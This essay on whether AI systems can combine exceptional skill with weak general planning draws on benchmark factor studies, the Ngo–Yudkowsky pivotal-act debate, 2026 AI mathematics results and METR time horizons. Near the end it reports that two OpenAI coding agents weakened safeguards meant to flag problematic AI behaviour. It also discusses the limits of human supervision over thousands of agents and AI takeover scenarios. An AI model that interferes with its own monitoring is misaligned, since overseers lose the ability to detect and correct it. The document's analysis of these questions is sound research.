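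If *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks solved at difficulty *h*, then:

*capability* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

*spread* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − *capability*²)

*generality* = 1 / *spread*

Two hypothetical systems take a test with equal numbers of tasks in two subjects, with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5. The second solves everything in one subject and nothing in the other, so it solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, and an average score would not distinguish them. The first has a spread of 0, which makes it as general as possible. The second has a spread of √(2 × 25 − 25), or 5, which gives it a generality of 0.2.

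Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality can vary separately, so very specialised systems can be highly capable. The measure suits the dispute better than a general factor does, because a system for a weak pivotal act would have to be both highly capable and very specialised. However, the result depends on how tasks are ranked by difficulty. A model that solves graduate-level physics problems but misreads a simple picture will look less general if tasks are ranked by how hard people find them than if they are ranked by how often other models fail.

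### Whether the tests measure planning

Most of these batteries contain nothing like general planning. Ilić and Gignac used questions with short answers, Kearns used puzzles, and Krakauer's main analyses added only short programs. Two of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed come closer. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes jobs on a computer by typing commands, and in τ-Bench it uses software tools to help a simulated customer. Both require several steps, and the model may have to change course when a step fails. Their loadings on the general factor were 0.83 and 0.82, about the same as a broad exam of academic knowledge.

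Four of Zhu's benchmarks were of this practical kind, including GDPval, which is meant to represent paid professional work, but they did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. For the practical benchmarks, three factors predicted slightly better than one general score, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted slightly better for the other eight benchmarks, and the advantage reversed with some prediction methods. These results give little evidence that practical work draws on an ability that the academic tests don't measure.

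This is some evidence that skill and planning come together by default. A set of graduate-level science questions had a loading of 0.94, so Spearman's model implies a correlation of about 0.79 with Terminal-Bench. If scores follow a normal distribution, a model 2 standard deviations above average on the science questions has about a 1 in 200 chance of being below average on Terminal-Bench. A developer who picks the best available language model for scientific work should therefore expect it to be one of the better models at multi-step tasks too. But this applies to models trained broadly, on much the same text, by companies that want to sell both abilities, so we can't infer from it how a system trained only on theorems would turn out.

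The main limit of a tower puzzle is that someone else sets the goal, and this is also true of the practical benchmarks. None of these studies includes anything like running a project for months.

A group of AI models could show a strong general factor even if every one of them resembled a savant, with far more skill than planning ability. Researchers rescale each benchmark so that the average model scores zero, which removes any difference between the benchmarks' average scores. Suppose that every model answers between 80% and 95% of science questions correctly but finishes only between 2% and 8% of long projects. If the models that are best at the questions are also best at the projects, the correlation between the two will be high despite the large gap in scores.

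Haznitrama and colleagues adapted neuropsychological tests that show how uneven models can be despite the factor. They gave ten models from 2025 three tests: Raven's Progressive Matrices, card sorting, and a search task in which a token keeps moving to a new box and the model should not reopen boxes that cannot contain it. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on Raven's puzzles in picture form correlated with that average at only 0.09. GPT-5 solved about 28% of these puzzles and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, about 49%, while people in an earlier study averaged 81%. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it does not establish that solving these puzzles is a separate ability.

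The search task comes closest to testing planning, because the model has to keep track of its earlier moves and use them to choose the next one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record. In the harder version, eight of the ten models scored at least 0.76 when the boxes were described in text, but seven scored below 0.14 when they saw only a picture. Some kept naming boxes that did not exist. Much of the failure therefore came from misreading the picture, so the low scores are weak evidence of poor planning.

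The models did best at card sorting, where several matched the human volunteers. This is weak evidence that they plan well, because EVR also did well on that test despite planning poorly.

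## What world-altering tasks demand, and what AI systems have shown

The third premise of the argument from human cases was that a world-altering task needs only exceptional skill. Nobody can check this directly, but we can rank intellectual tasks roughly by how much planning they leave to whoever does them, and see how far down the list AI systems had got by late 2026.

| Task | What the system receives | What it has to decide | How anyone knows it has succeeded |
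|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | The exact statement | Which smaller results to prove on the way | A computer can check the proof |
| Interpreting data someone else collected | The data and a question | Which explanations to consider | The explanation predicts new data, though a rival explanation may too |
| Designing experiments | A question | What to measure, in what order, and when to stop | The results rule out some explanations, sometimes after months |
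| Carrying a project through in the world | A broad aim | Nearly everything, including what to do when people or events interfere | Opinions may differ for years |

This order is not based on difficulty. Millions of people can run a shop and hardly anyone can settle a famous conjecture, but a shopkeeper has to deal with changes such as late deliveries, and the conjecture stays the same. Experiments and projects also can't be planned entirely in advance. Ten experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different ways. Nobody writes a plan for each of them, so someone has to look at every result and decide what to do next.

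### Why science may demand more than theorem-proving

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed most of these tasks in 2021. Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was having an AI research how to control advanced AI faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than having an AI design nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo saw it as a particularly hard scientific problem, so he wanted to know what science requires that theorem-proving does not.

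Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one reason and added two more. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model the world. They usually also have to design experiments, which means searching for a setup whose results depend on which hypothesis is true. An AI that does this is looking for actions with particular effects, and the same kind of search could find actions that serve any other purpose.

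Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from pure mathematics to moving around in a physical body. A file of the latest results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from what a person sees and hears. He did not think files of collider results alone could train an AI scientist, but he thought data closer to those files than to bodily experience plausibly could. The resulting scientist might not know that it was an AI or that anyone was training it.

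Yudkowsky accepted part of this, saying that an AI that only interprets observations it had no part in causing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". But he said training might still produce a system that could do active science, if such a system happened to be a simple solution to the problem. He also knew of no pivotal act that consists only of interpreting other people's data.

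Ngo then made the same argument about influencing the world, since doing good science requires much less influence than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the abilities needed to have any influence at all. In the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been hardly easier than making a hundred million, because even one takes knowledge and equipment that nobody had. Ngo agreed that the underlying abilities were what mattered, but thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about its own effects, depending on its training data.

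Ngo's example was an agent that reasons well for hours or days but forgets what it is doing within a week or a month, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text. He treated long-term memory as a separate skill that training might leave out. The agent resembles Shallice and Burgess's patients, who could not recall their intentions without a reminder, although the patients had lost an ability that the agent never had.

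Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with such an agent, and joked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He did not say that such an agent was impossible.

### Which systems solved the mathematics

The clearest results of 2026 are in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations produce infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof. A computer then checked it in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. The search took 88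 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years' worth, in less than four days. Ngo's agent could in principle have taken part, because no agent had to stay coherent for a week. A developer who can divide a problem among thousands of agents may not need any one of them to have a long memory.

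Quanta describes the model behind the agents only as advanced and unavailable to the public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trained it specially for mathematics. Other results clearly involved general-purpose models. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to find a similar blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model, without human input, found the core of a method for solving a logic problem much faster than many computer scientists had thought possible.

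In 2024 specialised provers were still ahead of general language models. That year Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad using a geometry program and AlphaProof, which had learned to write proofs in the formal language Lean. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

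Yudkowsky had expected that a theorem prover without wider agency would be comparatively easy to build. Developers mostly built general models instead, and these became outstanding at mathematics as well as programming and writing. This fits his view that searching for solutions to hard problems tends to find patterns that are useful elsewhere. But it is weak evidence that mathematics requires such breadth, because the largest companies put most of their money into general models, which they can sell to more people.

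Chess engines and AlphaFold show that a narrow system can be the best in the world at its task. A chess engine plans many moves ahead and changes its plan when its opponent makes an unexpected move, but it can do this only in chess. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for which two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories, so its task is close to interpreting data that someone else collected. It cannot decide which protein is worth studying or test its own predictions, so biologists do both.

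AlphaFold is therefore the best real example for the view that skill without general planning can change the world. It made a difficult part of biology fast and cheap. But it did only one step in a process that people planned, and the result falls far short of a pivotal act, as do the theorems. Yudkowsky complained that he could find no use for a mathematics-only mind, and his complaint still holds now that some AI systems are extremely good at mathematics.

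The theorems also confirm the first difference between proof and science that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. Software such as Lean can check a proof, but no similar checker can certify that an experiment was worth doing. The machine-written proof for the Euler equations passed Lean about a week after Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained it, while they were still struggling to understand it.

### Work with a longer or vaguer goal

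The broadest test of AI on paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The client sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. The latest scores are in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%.

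METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

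OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long OpenAI thought a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
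| METR time horizon, best public model | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while the best public model still failed more than half of a set of ordinary freelance projects. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was not public, but it fits Ngo's expectation of a wide gap between brilliance at mathematics and the ability to do everything else. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that the leading systems would be general, and Ngo was right that they would be much better at some things than others.

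However, the unevenness does not divide neatly into skill and planning. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Programming is supposed to be these systems' strongest skill, while watching a training run requires noticing trouble without a prompt, which patients with frontal-lobe damage might find hard. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to planning.

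### Whether agents lose the thread

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of whether agents fail because they cannot keep a long task going. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of a task, doubling the task's length would square its chance of success. In October the agents finished 46% of tasks in the shorter group, so they should have finished about 21% of those twice as long, but they finished 35%. In March the same calculation gives 5%, but they finished 13%. Longer tasks therefore lowered their success rate less than a constant hourly error rate would.

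The agents' success rate on the longer tasks also rose relative to their rate on the shorter ones, from 57% of that rate in March to 76% in October. If current training improved skill more than planning, this ratio should have fallen.

This evidence is only suggestive. A mixture of easy and very hard tasks would also make long tasks look better than the calculation predicts, because an agent that can do the easy ones will do them whether they are short or long. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing tasks better. Eight hours is also much shorter than Ngo's month.

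A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from METR's 27-hour time horizon. At the current rate, models would get there in about nine months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, an error of that size would change the projected date by only about four months.

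Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past progress through the easier range is a poor guide to future progress. Above 30 minutes, though, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, and the best models are now well beyond that point.

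Time horizons have a larger problem as a test of Ngo's example, because they measure how long a task takes a person. A model may finish a 27-hour task much sooner. Success shows that the model can do a large amount of connected work, but not that it could run for a month, with new information arriving every day, and still retain its goal.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmark tasks are also much tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap for OpenAI grew between June and October. METR did not measure the estimated lengths, which are extrapolated from a general capability score, and employees may give agents unusually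 awkward tasks. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. If agents improved as fast at real work as they do on benchmarks, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. If Naam is right that they are improving more slowly at real work, the delay will lengthen.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Yudkowsky's third demand, the design of experiments, is where the recent evidence is most interesting, because two tests give nearly opposite results.

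In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, and a separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran them, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model used the computing power spent on experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If designing experiments is planning, as Yudkowsky said, a general-purpose model now does at least one kind of planning better than human experts.

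METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities. The METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The two results look inconsistent because a test of AI abilities is a kind of experiment. The most likely explanation is that in *TasteVal* someone else had chosen the problem, and each experiment soon showed whether the approach was working. METR's models had to work out what was worth measuring, and they had no number to check whether they had got it right. The tower puzzle and the Hotel Task differ in a similar way, though even in the Hotel Task the examiner supplies the list of jobs. The models seem to be weakest at deciding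 what to do in the first place, a part of general planning that none of the psychologists' tests measure well.

That explanation also suggests why the weakness might last. Developers have improved models' mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Intelligence analysts and political forecasters have the same difficulty. The finding about people also applies to machines here, because the cause is a feature of the task.

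But people learn to choose good research questions despite poor feedback, so poor feedback does not make learning this impossible. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers. And although every model failed the test, we cannot tell from one test at one time whether the ability is months or years away.

The evidence suggests that AI systems' lag is closing quickly on work where someone else has set the goal and can recognise success. There are too few measurements to tell whether the gap in choosing goals and questions is closing as well. Neither gap looks much like savant syndrome, because a savant's planning difficulties usually last a lifetime, whereas developers replace a model within months, and the replacement has so far usually been better at long tasks too.

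A temporary gap might still be enough for a weak pivotal act, since the system would only need to stay limited until it had done its work. Ngo hoped for a long period in which AI could do useful research without being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone increased its computing power. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a system will stay limited for much less than five years, and its developer may not know exactly when that period ends.

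### Planning supplied from outside

A system that plans badly could also rely on people to plan for it. A teacher organised the pianist Rex Lewis-Clack's practice, and Kim Peek's father helped him with everyday life. Most experts work in organisations where someone else decides which jobs need doing. AlphaFold similarly depends on biologists to choose its tasks.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this into a general proposal. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) argues that AI is likely to develop as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task in limited time. His example of a superintelligent service is a translator with thorough knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, which improves its translations, but which only translates text. Some services would develop new services. The collection could eventually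 do anything, without a single agent in charge.

Drexler also pointed out that people use "intelligent" in two senses. We call a child intelligent because it learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. In machine learning, learning and ability are separate, because a developer can stop training a network and keep using it. That makes a machine easier to keep to one job than a person is, provided the developer trained it for only one job.

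He wanted to keep planning systems, and he deliberately chose a hard case, war planning. Commanders would not want to hand their power to a machine that guesses what they want, so the system would offer them options that strike different balances between, for example, military effect and harm to civilians. He thought strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to choose.

Drexler developed these ideas into a longer report, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of it explains them with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, an AI service that runs presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than a photo-editing program could run a spreadsheet. The review is sympathetic but raises some doubts. Planning a defence against nuclear attack offers few past examples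 to learn from, so it seems to need something like common sense, which people get from knowing about thousands of subjects. Drexler answered that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. The reviewer also suspected that agents would work better than services, which would put pressure on developers to build them.

The reviewer was largely right about both breadth and pressure. Drexler had doubted that training one system on everything made sense, because he could not see what single reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis in a robot body. Learning to predict text has taught models the first two. The leading companies now sell one model for translation, programming and mathematics, and they advertise how long it can work by itself. Drexler's proposal describes how people use these models better than it describes the models themselves, because most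 of the time someone still gives the model a task with a clear end and looks at the result.

The main objection to relying on people for planning is that the combination of people and AI services has the general ability that each part lacks. A company can design, build and sell an aircraft although none of its employees could do so alone. If an AI system coordinates the services, the dangerous ability has only moved to the coordinator, and the developer has gained nothing. If people coordinate them, defenders of the idea can reply that the combination is no more dangerous than the people in charge. The services have no aims of their own and stop working when people stop giving instructions.

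That reply is sound as long as people do the planning. They still do much of it at OpenAI, which insists that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But people can direct a project without planning every part of it. In the Navier–Stokes run, the mathematicians chose the goal and gave directions, while the agents must have made most of the smaller decisions. Even if fifty mathematicians had watched for all 88 hours, each would have been responsible for 200 agents.

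People also cannot assume that an agent with a limited task will leave their control over it intact. EconoTimes notes that in October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The incident shows that a system can interfere with its supervision while doing what looks like a limited task, though it does not show that the agents planned to escape control.

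The protection that people's choices give also depends on how well they can judge what the system offers, the first demand that Ngo and Yudkowsky identified. The mathematicians at OpenAI could rely on Lean to check proofs. Drexler's commanders would have no such checker and would have to trust that each option would do what the system predicted. A developer working within Yudkowsky's limit of three months to two years would be even worse off. Three months is long enough for people to choose between strategies, but not to check everything that 10,000 agents write while carrying one out.
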